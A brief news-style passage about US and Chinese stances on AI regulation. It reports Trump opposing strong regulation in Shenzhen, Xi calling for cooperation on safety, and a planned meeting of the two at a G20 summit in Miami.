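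For now, the United States is refusing a limit more clearly than China is. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Xi could easily sound cooperative, since nobody had presented him with a limit to accept or reject. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
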